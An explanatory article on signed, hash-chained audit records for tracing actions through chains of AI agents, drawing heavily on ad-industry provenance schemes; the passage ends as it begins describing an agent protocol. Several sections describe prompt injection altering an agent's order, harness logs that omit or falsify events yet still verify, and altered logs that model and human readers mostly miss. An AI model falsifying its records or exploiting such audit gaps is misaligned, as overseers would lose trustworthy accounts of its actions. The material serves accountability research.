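# Signed, hash-chained records for tracing actions through chains of AI agents, and where signing at each hop falls short

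## What do signatures and hash chains prove about a chain of agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to take actions, such as calling a tool, placing an order or passing part of its work to another agent. When work passes through three agents, each run by a different company, it can be hard to establish afterwards who did what. One remedy is for every party to sign a record of its own step that includes a short fingerprint of the previous record. The records form a chain that an outsider can check. A 2020 scheme called Ads.chain used this design to trace sales of advertising space, and in 2026 several research groups proposed versions of it for AI agents.

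Many multi-agent systems have a central program, the orchestrator, that plans the task, assigns its parts and receives every result. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) studies systems without an orchestrator. Each agent has its own operator, model and memory. It receives a task, does the part it can, and forwards the rest, with the results so far, to another agent it chooses. The overall plan consists only of these local choices, and no party sees all of it.

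The person or organisation that runs an agent is its deployer, and usually holds the key that signs the agent's records. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegating work to another deployer also assigns authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

### Ten laptops, or a hundred

A company, U, asks a planning agent, A, to buy 10 laptops. A delegates the search for a good price to B, a price-comparison agent, and B passes the purchase to C, a purchasing agent. The shop receives an order for 100 laptops. Different firms run A, B and C, and U has a contract only with the firm that runs A. Each handover is called a hop, and A, B and C are called intermediaries because they sit between U, which started the task, and the shop, which completes it.

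Many honest mistakes could have turned 10 into 100. A may have asked for prices at both quantities, to see whether the shop gave a bulk discount, and B may have forwarded the wrong line. C may have read "10" as ten cartons of ten. The change could also have been deliberate. Somebody could have hidden an instruction in a web page that B read, an attack called prompt injection. The shop would receive the same order in every case.

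### Logs that the suspect wrote

U can start by asking each firm for its log, but B's deployer wrote B's log, keeps it, and has a stake in its contents. That log also covers only B's part of the path. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records one agent's call to an outside service but not the agent that delegated the task to it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) calls this the attribution gap, in which every call carries a valid identity but nobody can trace it back to the person who asked for the work. The paper cites a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible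 for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations, but in the laptop purchase nobody operates such a layer.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on self-written logs. It audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one the harness (the code that calls tools for the model) is also the only writer of the record. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept an append-only log, which the same software writes.

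SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost parts of its records without anyone tampering with them. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. This, or a similar rejection over a malformed call, happened in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The records looked complete, and the researchers found the gaps only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

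Of the 365 unaltered records examined, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. Nothing in a log marks it as one of the 33, and careful reading doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and mixed the altered copies with clean ones. Their best model reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones, while a human panel flagged 37% and 10%. Malicious tools can falsify logs too, not just deployers. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write to a plain-text JSON file that such a tool can overwrite.

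### Four questions inside "attribution"

"Who did this?" sounds like one question. In the laptop case it is four, and they call for different evidence.

1. *Who released these exact bytes?* The shop holds a message with "100" in it, and somebody's system sent that message.
2. *Who authorised this hop?* C's deployer claims to have acted for B. B's deployer may never have approved the handover.
3. *Is the path complete?* C may have consulted another agent about bulk discounts and recorded nothing.
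4. *Who is responsible for the harm?* Somebody has to pay for 90 laptops that U did not want.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, separate the question about bytes from the question about authority and explain why an ordinary credential can leave both unanswered. A permission that B's deployer issued in the morning need not be tied to the bytes that C's system sends in the afternoon. If C's deployer signs a statement that B delegated the purchase, the signature shows that C's deployer made that claim, but not that B's deployer agreed to it.

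Completeness is harder to prove because the evidence would have to rule out unrecorded actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent's log lists three emails and all its signatures and links verify, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The paper's general argument considers two possible histories that leave identical records, where the claim under audit is true in one and false in the other. Any rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict on both, so a rule that is never wrong has to return "undecidable". This applies to whether C consulted an unrecorded agent if C's own log is the only evidence.

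Signed records alone cannot settle who is responsible for an action, which is a matter for contracts and courts. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes that each entry in a trace name who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it and under whose authority. Those fields would help U. Suppose they show that A asked for 10, B forwarded 100 and C ordered 100. The number changed at B, but C's deployer may have had a duty to query a tenfold jump, and U may have set no spending limit. Zhao and colleagues likewise say that audit verdicts in general do not by themselves decide liability.

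### Hashes, keys and signatures

A *hash* is a short string that a fixed public procedure computes from a piece of data. Hashing A's message to B always produces the same string, but changing "10" to "100" in the message produces a different one. Good hash functions are collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same hash. Because computing a hash requires no secret, anyone who alters the message can compute a new hash for it, so a hash alone is no evidence of who wrote the message.

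A *digital signature* identifies a message's author. B's deployer generates two matching keys, keeps the *private key* secret and publishes the *public key*. To sign a message, its software usually hashes the message and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the result, including a lawyer for U who has never dealt with B's deployer. In *Digital Signatures*, the US standards institute NIST lists two assurances that a signature provides: that the claimed signatory signed the data, and that nobody has modified it since.

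The public key is only a long number, though, and doesn't identify its owner. The *key registry* is the list that links the number to B's deployer, so a signature is only as trustworthy as that list. Liu and Yu assume a registry that restricts who can enrol. If anyone can enrol, a fraudster can register as a laptop purchaser and produce signatures that verify.

Two parties could also protect their messages with a *message authentication code*, which takes less computation than a signature. The sender and the intended receivers must share one secret key, as NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* explains. Say B and C share such a key and C receives "buy 100" with a valid code. C's deployer can be confident that the message came from B, because only B and C have the key and the deployer knows that it did not write the message itself. The code doesn't help U decide which of them wrote the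 message, because C's deployer could have made it too.

Signatures avoid this problem because only one party can make them. This advantage is called *non-repudiation*. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can use the signature as evidence before a third party, and the signer cannot easily disown it later. This depends on the private key staying secret. Surapani and colleagues note that when a person approves a task and software works out the details, a signature can prove that the key holder signed, but not that a human understood and intended the specific order that followed. This is because no cryptographic record exists of the model's reasoning between the approval and the order.

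### Two records, checked by hand

Here are two neighbouring records from the laptop purchase, showing only the relevant fields. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters. Hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | L-17 | L-17 |
| From | A | B |
| To | B | C |
| Work handed on | Find the best price for 100 laptops | Buy 100 laptops from the shop |
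| Hash of previous record | 5c02 (U's request) | 9e41 (record 1) |
| Signature | A's deployer | B's deployer |

In the notation of Laws and colleagues, mᵢ is the content of record i without its signature, H is the hash function, and the signature is σᵢ = Sign(H(mᵢ)). One of the fields inside mᵢ is H(mᵢ₋₁), the hash of the record before. An auditor therefore makes two checks:

- the signature check, Vrfy(H(mᵢ), σᵢ) = 1, with the public key that the registry lists for the sender;
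- the link check, that the previous-hash field in record i equals a freshly computed H(mᵢ₋₁).

In this version, A made the error by asking B about 100 laptops. Someone later changes the 100 in record 1 to 10, which would make B look like the source of the error. The hash of record 1 then becomes 03d7.

If a storage administrator without the private key made the change, both checks fail. The old signature was made for 9e41, so it doesn't match 03d7, and record 2 still contains 9e41.

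If A's deployer altered the record, it can sign the new version, and the signature check passes. The link check still fails, because record 2, which B's deployer signed, contains 9e41. Replacing that with 03d7 would fix the link but invalidate B's signature, and A's deployer cannot produce a new one. The chain therefore catches a change that signatures alone would miss, because a party that can rewrite its own record cannot also rewrite its neighbour's. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents with the same previous-hash field, describes a change to an old entry as breaking the chain from that point forward. The change itself breaks only one link, but repairing that link changes the next record, which breaks the link after it, and so on to the end of the chain.

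The failed link proves that the two records, as they stand, do not match. It does not show who is at fault, since B's deployer could have written a wrong hash into record 2 from the start. Laws and colleagues suspect both parties in such a case. B's deployer can clear itself if it kept the original record 1, with A's valid signature over the figure of 100.

The last record in a chain has less protection than the earlier ones. If B's deployer changes the 100 in record 2 and signs the record again, both checks still pass on these two records. Only a later record that contains the old hash, or a copy held by C, would expose the change.

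### A signed statement can be false

Both checks compare records only with keys and with one another, so a false record can pass them. A signature shows who vouched for a statement, but not whether the statement is true. Suppose B finds laptops at 590 euros, but B's deployer signs a record that gives the shop's price of 640 as the lowest on the market. The signature and every link still verify. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that signing establishes who sent what to whom but not whether the sender did the computation faithfully. Liu and Yu accept this limit in their own design, in which the deployer's software signs whatever the agent releases. If an attacker steered the agent, the software would sign the resulting output, and the record would accurately show that the agent released it.

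Dai and colleagues gave aider, a coding harness, a hash chain over its own log and then made it record events falsely while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection on four levels (none, append-only, hash-chained, signed). This is a sensible scale for how well a log resists later alteration, but a log can reach the highest level even if its writer recorded false entries from the start.

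*PCM* (2026), a message protocol for agents, counts a claim as proven only if it rests on records that a party other than the agent wrote. In its benchmark of real and false claims, it marked all 72 that rested on the agent's own report as unproven, whether or not they were signed. A signed falsehood is still of some use to U, because once B's deployer has signed the figure of 640 euros, it can't credibly say later that it quoted 590.

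## How does Ads.chain sign each step of an ad sale?

*Establishing Trust in Online Advertising With Signed Transactions* (Pastor, Cuevas and colleagues, 2020) describes Ads.chain, a protocol for signing and linking records of the sale of advertising space on websites and in apps. An ad sale resembles the laptop purchase because several companies handle one request in turn, each relies on what its neighbour passes on, and the advertiser who pays for it all sees only a summary report afterwards.

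### From a web page to an advertiser

When a reader opens an article on a newspaper's site, a snippet of code called an ad-tag makes the browser request an ad from the newspaper's ad server. If the newspaper has already sold the space privately, the server returns the buyer's ad. Otherwise it passes the request to a sell-side platform, a company that sells space for publishers, which forwards it to an ad exchange. The exchange describes the space, the site and the reader in a bid request, which it sends to several demand-side platforms, where advertisers set up their campaigns. The exchange picks a winning bid, and the address of the winning ad travels back along the same route to the browser. The whole process takes less than a second, and most exchanges allow under 300 milliseconds for the auction.

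The buyer's platform can't check what the bid request says about the site. A fraudster can therefore run automated browsers and label their requests with the address of a well-known newspaper, whose ad space sells for more, a practice called domain spoofing. News UK, which publishes The Sun and The Times, measured it with a two-hour blackout test. Digiday's *News UK finds high levels of domain spoofing* reports that buyers made 2.9 million bids an hour on fake space carrying the two papers' names, and that News UK estimated the waste at £700,000 a month. The 3ve botnet, which authorities dismantled in 2018, was a network of 1.7 million infected computers. According to *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), it sent 3 to 12 billion bid requests a day in the name of legitimate publishers and cost businesses $29 million.

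### Only one company may resell at a time

Pastor and colleagues list six requirements for a protocol that would make such sales traceable. Three of them come from the market. The protocol has to work at the industry's scale of around a trillion ads a day, add only a few milliseconds to each sale, and fit into the messages that companies already exchange. These are ad-tags on the selling side and messages in the OpenRTB format between exchanges and buyers' platforms. A company that does not use Ads.chain can ignore the extra fields, but this leaves a gap in the chain.

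Two more requirements are that no company can deny a step it took and that others can audit the chain during the sale and at any time afterwards.

The remaining requirement, which shapes the design most, is that only one company at a time may hold the right to resell the ad space, and others must be able to verify which company that is. Pastor and colleagues call this right *custody*. It is needed because a publisher's signature alone does not stop copying. Publishers signed their ad requests under ads.cert 1.0, an earlier draft that the industry's standards body, IAB Tech Lab, never released as a standard. A dishonest platform could still take one genuine signed request from an infected browser and sell copies of it, each with a valid signature, to different buyers.

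Ads.chain requires each signer to name one successor by its internet domain, and only that successor may add the next record.

### One sale, four records

Here is a sale with four players. The domain names and most of the details are invented.

| Who signs | What it states about the sale | Link to the previous record | Named successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher, news.example | Transaction identifier, reader's IP address, width 300, height 250, position "bottom of page" | None | sellside.example |
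| Sell-side platform, sellside.example | Minimum price | Publisher's signature | exchange.example |
| Exchange, exchange.example | Winning price | Sell-side platform's signature | buyer.example |
| Buyer's platform, buyer.example | Advertiser, campaign, ad shown | Exchange's signature | The sale ends here |

The publisher's server creates its record when the reader's browser requests the page. The *transaction identifier* is a 128-bit number built from the time in nanoseconds, a server code and a process code, so that no two sales by the same publisher share one. A single server could generate 128 billion unique identifiers a second. If the same identifier appears twice, somebody has probably reused an old request.

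The *IP address* is the network address of the device that asked for the page. An advertiser can compare it with the address of the device that later fetches the ad. Devices in a home or office often share one address, and a phone's address changes when it moves from wifi to a mobile network, so Pastor and colleagues go too far in describing the address as "foolproof".

The publisher's record reaches the sell-side platform through the reader's browser, which may be running on an infected machine, so the publisher must sign the record from the first hop. In an app, the request starts on the phone instead of the publisher's server, so the app drafts the record and asks the publisher's server to sign it.

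The sell-side platform then checks the publisher's signature. If the check fails, it rejects the sale and tells the publisher. Otherwise, it writes its own record, which contains the publisher's signature, the platform's data and the exchange's domain name. It signs these together and sends both records on. Each later player does the same, so a sale with *n* players produces *n* records.

In the laptop example, each record contained the hash of the one before. Ads.chain uses the previous signature instead. Write dᵢ for the data that player i adds, sᵢ for the successor it names and σᵢ for its signature. Then

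- σ₁ = Sign(H(identifier, IP address, d₁, s₁)) for the publisher;
- σᵢ = Sign(H(σᵢ₋₁, dᵢ, sᵢ)) for everyone after it,

where each player signs with its own private key. The link does the same job as a hash, because a changed record needs a new signature.

### How a verifier knows what was signed, and by whom

An ad request can carry many labelled values, such as "width = 300", and each company signs only some of them. To check a signature, the verifier has to rebuild the exact string that the signer hashed. If a value were missing or two were in the wrong order, the hash would differ and a genuine signature would fail the check.

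Each record therefore includes a list of labels, which Pastor and colleagues call the *keys-string*. The publisher's list might be "identifier, IP, width, height, position, successor". The verifier looks up the value under each label, joins the values in that order, computes the SHA-256 hash and checks the signature against it. The values are already in the request, so each player adds only three short strings: the successor's name, the list and the signature.

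The paper describes a signature that covers the values but not their labels, which leaves a small weakness. Suppose a dishonest exchange swaps "width" and "height" in the publisher's list and relabels the two numbers to match. The values are still 300 and 250, in that order, so the signature verifies, but the request now describes a space 250 wide and 300 high. If signers also signed the list, the signature would not verify after the swap.

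The verifier also needs each signer's public key. Ads.chain has no key registry and relies on the certificates that already secure web traffic. A certification authority, which browsers trust to issue these certificates, checks that an applicant controls a domain and then signs a certificate that ties the applicant's public key to that domain. Pastor and colleagues propose a separate certificate for a subdomain such as ads.news.example, so that the signer uses this key only for ad sales. The first time a verifier checks a signer's signature, it fetches the certificate from the signer's server and keeps the key for later checks.

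The verifier uses the successor's name to choose the key for checking the next record. Because news.example named sellside.example, the next record must verify under sellside.example's key. A fraudster who labels requests with the newspaper's address fails at the first record, because they hold no certified key for news.example. The certificate shows only that the key holder controlled the domain, not which company is behind it.

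This arrangement also helps with one of the problems in the laptop purchase, where C's deployer could sign a statement that B had delegated the work without B's deployer agreeing. In Ads.chain, the party that hands over the work signs the handover, so a company cannot insert itself into the chain by claiming that another party chose it.

### The auction, where nobody knows the successor yet

Ads.chain has the exchange sign twice. Bidders need to see the chain before they bid, because otherwise they would have no evidence about what they are buying. But when the exchange sends out bid requests, it cannot name its successor because nobody has won yet.

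1. With the bid requests, the exchange sends the records of the publisher and the sell-side platform, followed by a temporary record of its own that does not hand the space to anyone. Bidders can check the earlier records and confirm that the sell-side platform named this exchange, which gives it the right to hold the auction.
2. When the auction ends, the exchange signs a final record that names the winner's domain. It sends this record to the winner alone, inside the billing notice, a message that OpenRTB already defines.
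3. The winner signs the last record, which names the advertiser, the campaign and the ad. The temporary record does not appear in the chain that the advertiser receives.

A losing bidder still has a copy of the temporary chain, but it cannot resell the space, because no record names it as successor.

A dishonest exchange could sign two final records for the same ad space, each naming a different winner, and bill both. Both chains would pass every check. The fraud would come out only if somebody compared the two chains and saw the same transaction identifier with two successors. The exchange's own signatures would then be the evidence against it, but the protocol does not include that comparison. Pastor and colleagues consider a blockchain too slow for recording each step during a sale, but they suggest that one could help verify afterwards that each finished chain is unique. Without some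 such check, a buyer can verify that its chain gives it custody, but cannot rule out another chain that gives custody to someone else.

### Publishers who sell by several routes

Single custody is also stricter than the way publishers sell. Digiday describes requests for a single ad space going out five, ten or even twenty times. Some of this is abuse, such as loops of resellers that hide where a request came from. But publishers also send duplicate requests for reasons the industry widely accepts. Some buyers' platforms prefer a particular route, and a publisher may offer the same space at a low price without data and at a higher price with it. Ben Hovaness, an executive at the advertising group Omnicom, estimates in AdExchanger's *Programmatic peacekeeping* that duplicated bidding costs the industry $5 billion a year.

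Hovaness co-chairs an industry council that published voluntary guidance on the problem in September 2026. The guidance asks companies to send each partner only one request per ad opportunity and integration route (Rijo, 2026, *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide*). A publisher can still offer the same space through as many partners as it likes.

In Ads.chain, a publisher that offers a space to five platforms at once would in effect hold its own auction, so it would have to give all five a temporary record and send the winner a final one. Pastor and colleagues work out only the case in which an exchange holds the auction. If the publisher's signature were temporary too, the sell-side platform would have to sign again when the publisher replaced it, because the platform's record contains that signature. The exchange would then have to sign again as well.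 This is possible in principle, but it adds messages to a sale that has to finish within a second.

### What an auditor can conclude

Suppose the exchange changes "bottom" to "top" in the publisher's record to pass off a space at the bottom of the page as one at the top. The publisher's signature would then fail. If the publisher were in on the fraud and signed the new version, the link to the sell-side platform's record would fail instead.

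A failed signature shows only that somebody changed the record after the publisher signed it, although Pastor and colleagues say that the advertiser, or any later player, can easily identify who changed an earlier record. Everyone must check the chain before adding to it, which narrows the search. If the buyer's platform receives a broken chain from the exchange, the exchange either changed the record or passed on a chain it should have rejected. The advertiser gets the chain from the buyer's platform, so it has to count that platform among the suspects too.

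The paper leaves open who should audit the chains. Advertisers could check their own purchases, each publisher could appoint an auditor for its sites, or one central body could collect all the chains. The first option works only if buyers' platforms give advertisers the chains, and Pastor and colleagues assume they will.

When every check succeeds, the auditor knows which domains' keys signed, what each signer stated, and that each signer after the publisher was the one named by the signer before it, but the statements may still be false. AdExchanger's *Why does ad tech still fail to spot and stop MFA-fueled schemes* describes an allegation by the research firm Adalytics that bid requests for pages on a Forbes subdomain, "www3", carried the main site's address instead. The Trade Desk, a large platform for ad buyers, had reportedly blocked the subdomain for years, yet ads bought through platforms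 with such blocks still appeared there. With signed records, an auditor could have looked for the earliest record with the wrong address, and its signer could not credibly have denied signing it.

If a publisher signs false auction details, the chain is still valid, and only someone who compares the records with the publisher's page would notice. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* reports that websites of the newspaper group Gannett, including USA Today, appeared to misstate auction details in the code on their own pages. A valid chain also doesn't show that a person saw the ad, because an infected computer that loads the newspaper's real page receives a genuine signed record, just as a reader does.

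### Evidence from a laboratory

Pastor and colleagues built a working version on a small private cloud, with a publisher, a sell-side platform, an exchange, a buyer's platform and a server for the final ad, and published the code. In their tests, signing and checking records usually added no more than a few milliseconds at each company with a suitable signature algorithm.

The tests measured speed and computing load. Each auction had one bidder, and the exchange waited a fixed 120 milliseconds before declaring it the winner, so the prototype never handled a losing bidder. All the certificates came from a single private authority that every player already trusted. No player altered a record or sold a space twice. The case that Ads.chain exposes cheating is therefore based on the properties of signatures, not on an experiment. The paper leaves to future work the software that would scan chains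 for misconduct.

Even full adoption of Ads.chain would reach only part of the market. According to the Media Rating Council's *Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), the vast majority of auction-based ad spending goes through search, social media and retail platforms where one company runs the whole auction. Sales that use OpenRTB make up a smaller share.

When the paper appeared in December 2020, Pastor and colleagues were still looking for advertising companies to try Ads.chain in live systems. They last revised the preprint in January 2021. No account of a live trial has surfaced since, though a company could have run one without publishing the results.

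## What does the advertising industry itself use, and why?

The industry adopted three unsigned lists, ads.txt, sellers.json and the SupplyChain object, while Ads.chain remained a research project. IAB Tech Lab also designed two cryptographic schemes under the name ads.cert. In the first, publishers would have signed their requests. The second, current version uses a code that, by design, outsiders cannot use as evidence.

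### Three lists without signatures

In the sale of news.example's ad space through sellside.example and exchange.example, suppose the newspaper has account 4711 at sellside.example, and sellside.example has account 88 at exchange.example.

| List | Who writes it | Entries in the example | What remains unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ads.txt (2017) | The publisher, on its own website | sellside.example, 4711, DIRECT; exchange.example, 88, RESELLER | Whether the newspaper offered this particular space |
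| sellers.json (2019) | Each platform or exchange, on its own website | 4711 belongs to news.example, a publisher; 88 belongs to sellside.example, an intermediary | Whether the ad will appear on the account holder's site |
| SupplyChain object (2019) | Each seller in turn, inside the bid request | sellside.example, 4711; exchange.example, 88; complete = 1 | Whether the request really took this route |

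A buyer's platform reads the route in the SupplyChain object, looks up both accounts in the newspaper's ads.txt file, and checks their owners in the two sellers.json files. These checks stop a stranger who labels requests with the newspaper's address, because ads.txt doesn't list the stranger's account. But they don't stop fraud by a seller that the newspaper lists. The exchange could invent a request for a space that the newspaper never offered, fill in the two public account numbers, and pass every check. Curt Larson, who helped write the first ads.cert, described this loophole in Digiday's *Ads.cert is the digital media's latest effort to combat fraud*, saying that buyers have to trust that the other companies are not complicit.

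The *complete* flag is 1 if the chain runs back to the site's owner and 0 otherwise. PPC Land's *SupplyChain object* explains that the first seller sets the flag to 1 and later sellers copy it. A seller that receives a request without the object starts a new one with the flag at 0. The flag is only a declaration, so if the exchange wanted to hide sellside.example, it could delete that entry and still declare the chain complete. A careful buyer could still notice that account 88 belongs to an intermediary, because the newspaper's ads.txt file marks it RESELLER and the exchange's sellers.json file should agree, though both files are also declarations.

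Sellers also have a reason to hide hops, because buyers use the object to find shorter routes. PPC Land cites an IAB Spain estimate that publishers receive 70% to 80% of an advertiser's money through direct connections and 40% to 50% through indirect ones.

Even when the 1 is accurate, it covers only the companies that receive a share of the payment. The list can omit software that handles the request without taking a share. In June 2026 IAB Tech Lab proposed a version 1.1 that would add companies with "technical custody" of a request, such as ad servers, and mark them as unpaid. Like the existing entries, these would be declarations. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* (2026) reports that the public could comment until 21 August.

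### How often the lists are wrong

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) compared 251 misinformation sites with 251 other sites of similar popularity. Ads.txt named an account missing from the exchange's sellers.json file on 83% of the misinformation sites and 65% of the others. It marked an intermediary's account as DIRECT on 64% of the misinformation sites and 51% of the others. The paper calls the missing accounts "fabricated", but probably not all of them were, since an old entry or a gap in the exchange's file would look the same.

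The paper's main subject is *dark pooling*, in which unrelated sites share one seller account. A newspaper may legitimately use one account for several sites it owns. But it could let an unrelated site use the account for a cut of the revenue, and the buyer's checks would pass in both cases. An intermediary can also create such a pool without the newspaper's knowledge. When Vekaria and colleagues loaded 669 misinformation sites in a browser, they found 297 shared accounts in use, at least 203 of which were shared by sites with different owners. They wrote to 55 well-known brands whose ads had appeared on such sites. Eleven replied, and eight said they had not known about the ads or intended them.

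*Welcome to the Dark Side* (2023) found one account that 42,412 websites listed as DIRECT, which would mean that one publisher controlled them all. The ad network that issued the account publicly listed it as belonging to an intermediary, 33Across. So many site owners are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently, and the paper suggests that resellers may give their clients ready-made entries to paste in. More than 26,000 accounts had at least one such mismatch between ads.txt and sellers.json.

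The SupplyChain object has similar problems. *SupplyChain Object Deep Dive* (Vickers, 2023) reports figures from one week of requests seen by HUMAN Security, which sells fraud detection. The object was present in 79% of requests. Of these objects, 98% were marked complete, but only 42% passed validation. Vickers thinks most of the failures were honest errors, because it is unlikely that more than half of all ad space is fraudulent. But if honest sellers fail the check most of the time, an auditor can learn little from a failed check about who is cheating.

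Newer figures are better, at least for news sites. In a 2025 IAB Europe study of 2,054 European news publishers, summarised by PPC Land, 73% had an ads.txt file and about 79% of the entries matched a sellers.json entry.

### One signature, from the publisher

IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.cert v1.0* (2018) was a beta draft that borrowed its approach from DKIM, a standard with which mail servers sign outgoing email. The publisher, or one system acting for it, signs each request once, at the start. The signature covers a small set of fields:

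- the transaction identifier and the time;
- the site's domain;
- the reader's consent and the device's network address and identifiers;
- the type of ad and, for video, its width and height.

Later sellers can't change these fields without breaking the signature. The exchange in the example also can't invent a request, because it doesn't have the newspaper's private key. The publisher signs the labels together with the values, as in "domain=newsite.com", so swapping the labels "width" and "height" would break the signature too. In Ads.chain, that swap could go unnoticed.

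The sellers after the publisher sign nothing, however, so the signature is no evidence of what they did. IAB Tech Lab chose a single signature as a compromise between security and complexity, and left room for exchanges to add signatures later. It also listed frauds that the draft would not stop, including automated visits, changing the size of a display ad, and selling one space to several bidders.

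Two further abuses use genuine signatures. One is *impression replay*, the copying of signed requests, which Ads.chain tries to prevent by naming a successor. An exchange can use a copied request to place the winning ad in a less valuable space. Buyers can reject requests with old timestamps and look for repeated identifiers, but according to the draft, they will probably look for repeats only after the sale.

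In *compelled request signing*, a fraudster's site loads the newspaper's page inside a frame. The newspaper's ad server handles this as a visit and signs a request. Payment for that request would go to the newspaper, but the fraudster can replay it to sell space on another site, without stealing a key or altering a field. The newspaper can try to block such frames, and buyers can check which page contained the ad, although only some browsers reveal this.

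### A code that only the recipient can check

IAB Tech Lab announced ads.cert 2.0 in September 2021 and published its specifications in January 2022. Its *Ads.Cert* page calls version 2.0 a "complete departure" from the 2018 design.

The new version started from a problem in streaming video. A server often inserts ads into a programme before the programme reaches the viewer, then sends the buyer's server a message that the ads ran. These messages come from data centres, so a fraudster can rent a server from the same cloud provider, pose as a real ad-insertion company and report ads that nobody saw. The recipient therefore needs to know which company sent each message.

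Each company publishes a public key under an internet domain that serves as its "call sign". Two companies can then compute a shared secret without sending it to each other. In an example with small numbers, everyone knows 3 and 17.

1. The insertion company picks the private key 6. It computes 3⁶ = 729, divides by 17 and publishes the remainder, 15.
2. The buyer's platform picks the private key 7. It computes 3⁷ = 2,187 and publishes the remainder, 11.
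3. The insertion company raises the platform's 11 to its own power of 6. The remainder is 8.
4. The platform raises the company's 15 to its own power of 7. The remainder is also 8.

The shared secret is 8. An outsider who sees 15 and 11 could find it by trial and error in this example. IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Authenticated Connections Protocol Specification* (2022) uses an elliptic-curve version of the exchange with 256-bit keys, which are too long to find by trial and error.

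The sender then attaches a message authentication code. With K for the shared secret, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, the code is

t = HMAC(K, m ‖ H(body)),

where HMAC is a standard way to build such a code from a hash function. The string m names the sender and the recipient and includes the time and a random number. A second code also covers the web address that the sender contacted. The recipient computes the codes again with the same K and compares them.

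A match ties the message to the other holder of K, but does not show that the holder is reputable. IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Primer* (2022) says anyone can register a domain and join within minutes, so outside organisations would have to vet the businesses behind the call signs.

### Why the code is no use to an auditor

IAB Tech Lab gives two reasons for not using signatures. The first is the computation they require, which matters because the industry handles an enormous number of bid requests. But signing added only a few milliseconds in laboratory tests of Ads.chain, so this reason alone doesn't seem decisive.

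The second reason, which IAB Tech Lab considers more important, is that outsiders can check a signature too. To protect privacy and prevent unintended uses, IAB Tech Lab chose a code that outsiders cannot check and that the recipient could have forged, which gives the sender "plausible deniability". One of the design principles in *Authentic Connections* (Lopez and Sell, 2023) is that ads.cert "must not be usable as proof an activity occurred".

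Suppose the insertion company bills for 10,000 ads, but the buyer's platform says the company reported only 1,000. Each gives an auditor a copy of the report with a code attached. The auditor can't check either code without K. If the two companies reveal K, both codes are valid, because each company can compute HMAC(K, m ‖ H(body)) for any report. The auditor learns only that one of the two companies wrote each report.

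If the insertion company signed its reports, the platform's copy would be strong evidence against the company. The company might still produce a second signed report for 10,000, but it would then have to explain why it had signed both.

The problem gets worse over several hops, because such a code only protects two honest neighbours from everyone else. If news.example sends its request to sellside.example with a code, the advertiser at the far end can't check it and has to trust sellside.example. Sellside.example could even write a request that the newspaper never sent and attach a valid code to it.

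The choice was reasonable for a company worried about leaked business data, but the deniability it provides also helps a company that cheats. Firms that run AI agents also have secrets in their messages and would face a similar choice.

### What companies use in 2026

In January 2023, Lopez and Sell, who work at HUMAN Security and support ads.cert, described its adoption as slow. Published counts of its users are hard to find. A year later, IAB Tech Lab still listed Authenticated Delivery, a protocol meant to protect bid requests along the whole supply path, as future work. Companies can attach the existing codes to bid requests, but each code covers a single connection. In mid-2026, IAB Tech Lab's table of standards still dated the latest ads.cert release to January 2022.

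The three unsigned lists are better established. Companies must support all three as protection against fraud to obtain Gold Standard certification from the trade body IAB UK, according to PPC Land's *OpenX says 100% of its supply meets IAB UK Gold Standard rules*.

Standards for AI agents that trade ads have so far dealt with other problems. *Explaining ARTF* (Rijo, 2026) describes IAB Tech Lab's Agentic Real Time Framework, which lets one company run its software inside another company's auction. For example, a fraud-detection firm packages its program and gives it to the exchange, which runs it in its own data centre. The program proposes changes to the bid request, and the exchange accepts or rejects them. This avoids sending the request across the internet and waiting for an answer. But because the program runs on the exchange's machines, an outsider who wants to know what it proposed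 would probably depend on the exchange's logs.

In April 2026 the ad-tech entrepreneur Brian O'Kelley proposed adagents.json, a file in which publishers declare whom they authorise to sell their ad space. PPC Land presents it as a challenge to the existing lists. Like ads.txt, it covers only who may sell, so an authorised agent can still misreport what it did in a particular sale.

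## How does the same design work for AI agents?

In November 2026 Laws and colleagues published the Verified Execution Trace, the fullest version so far of signed, linked records for AI agents. Its design is very similar to that of Ads.chain, though they do not cite Ads.chain and credit the technique to a 1991 paper on time-stamping documents.

### Finding the next agent

The protocol is for systems without an orchestrator, such as the one described in *AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which Laws and colleagues used for their tests. Every AgentNet agent has a router, which decides what to do with an incoming task, and an executor, which does the work. The router can forward the task, split it, or hand it to its own executor. To choose, it prompts a language model with other agents' claimed abilities and the results of similar past tasks. AgentNet also strengthens connections between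 agents that have worked together successfully and drops weak ones. A task's route therefore depends on past experience, and nobody can list it in advance.

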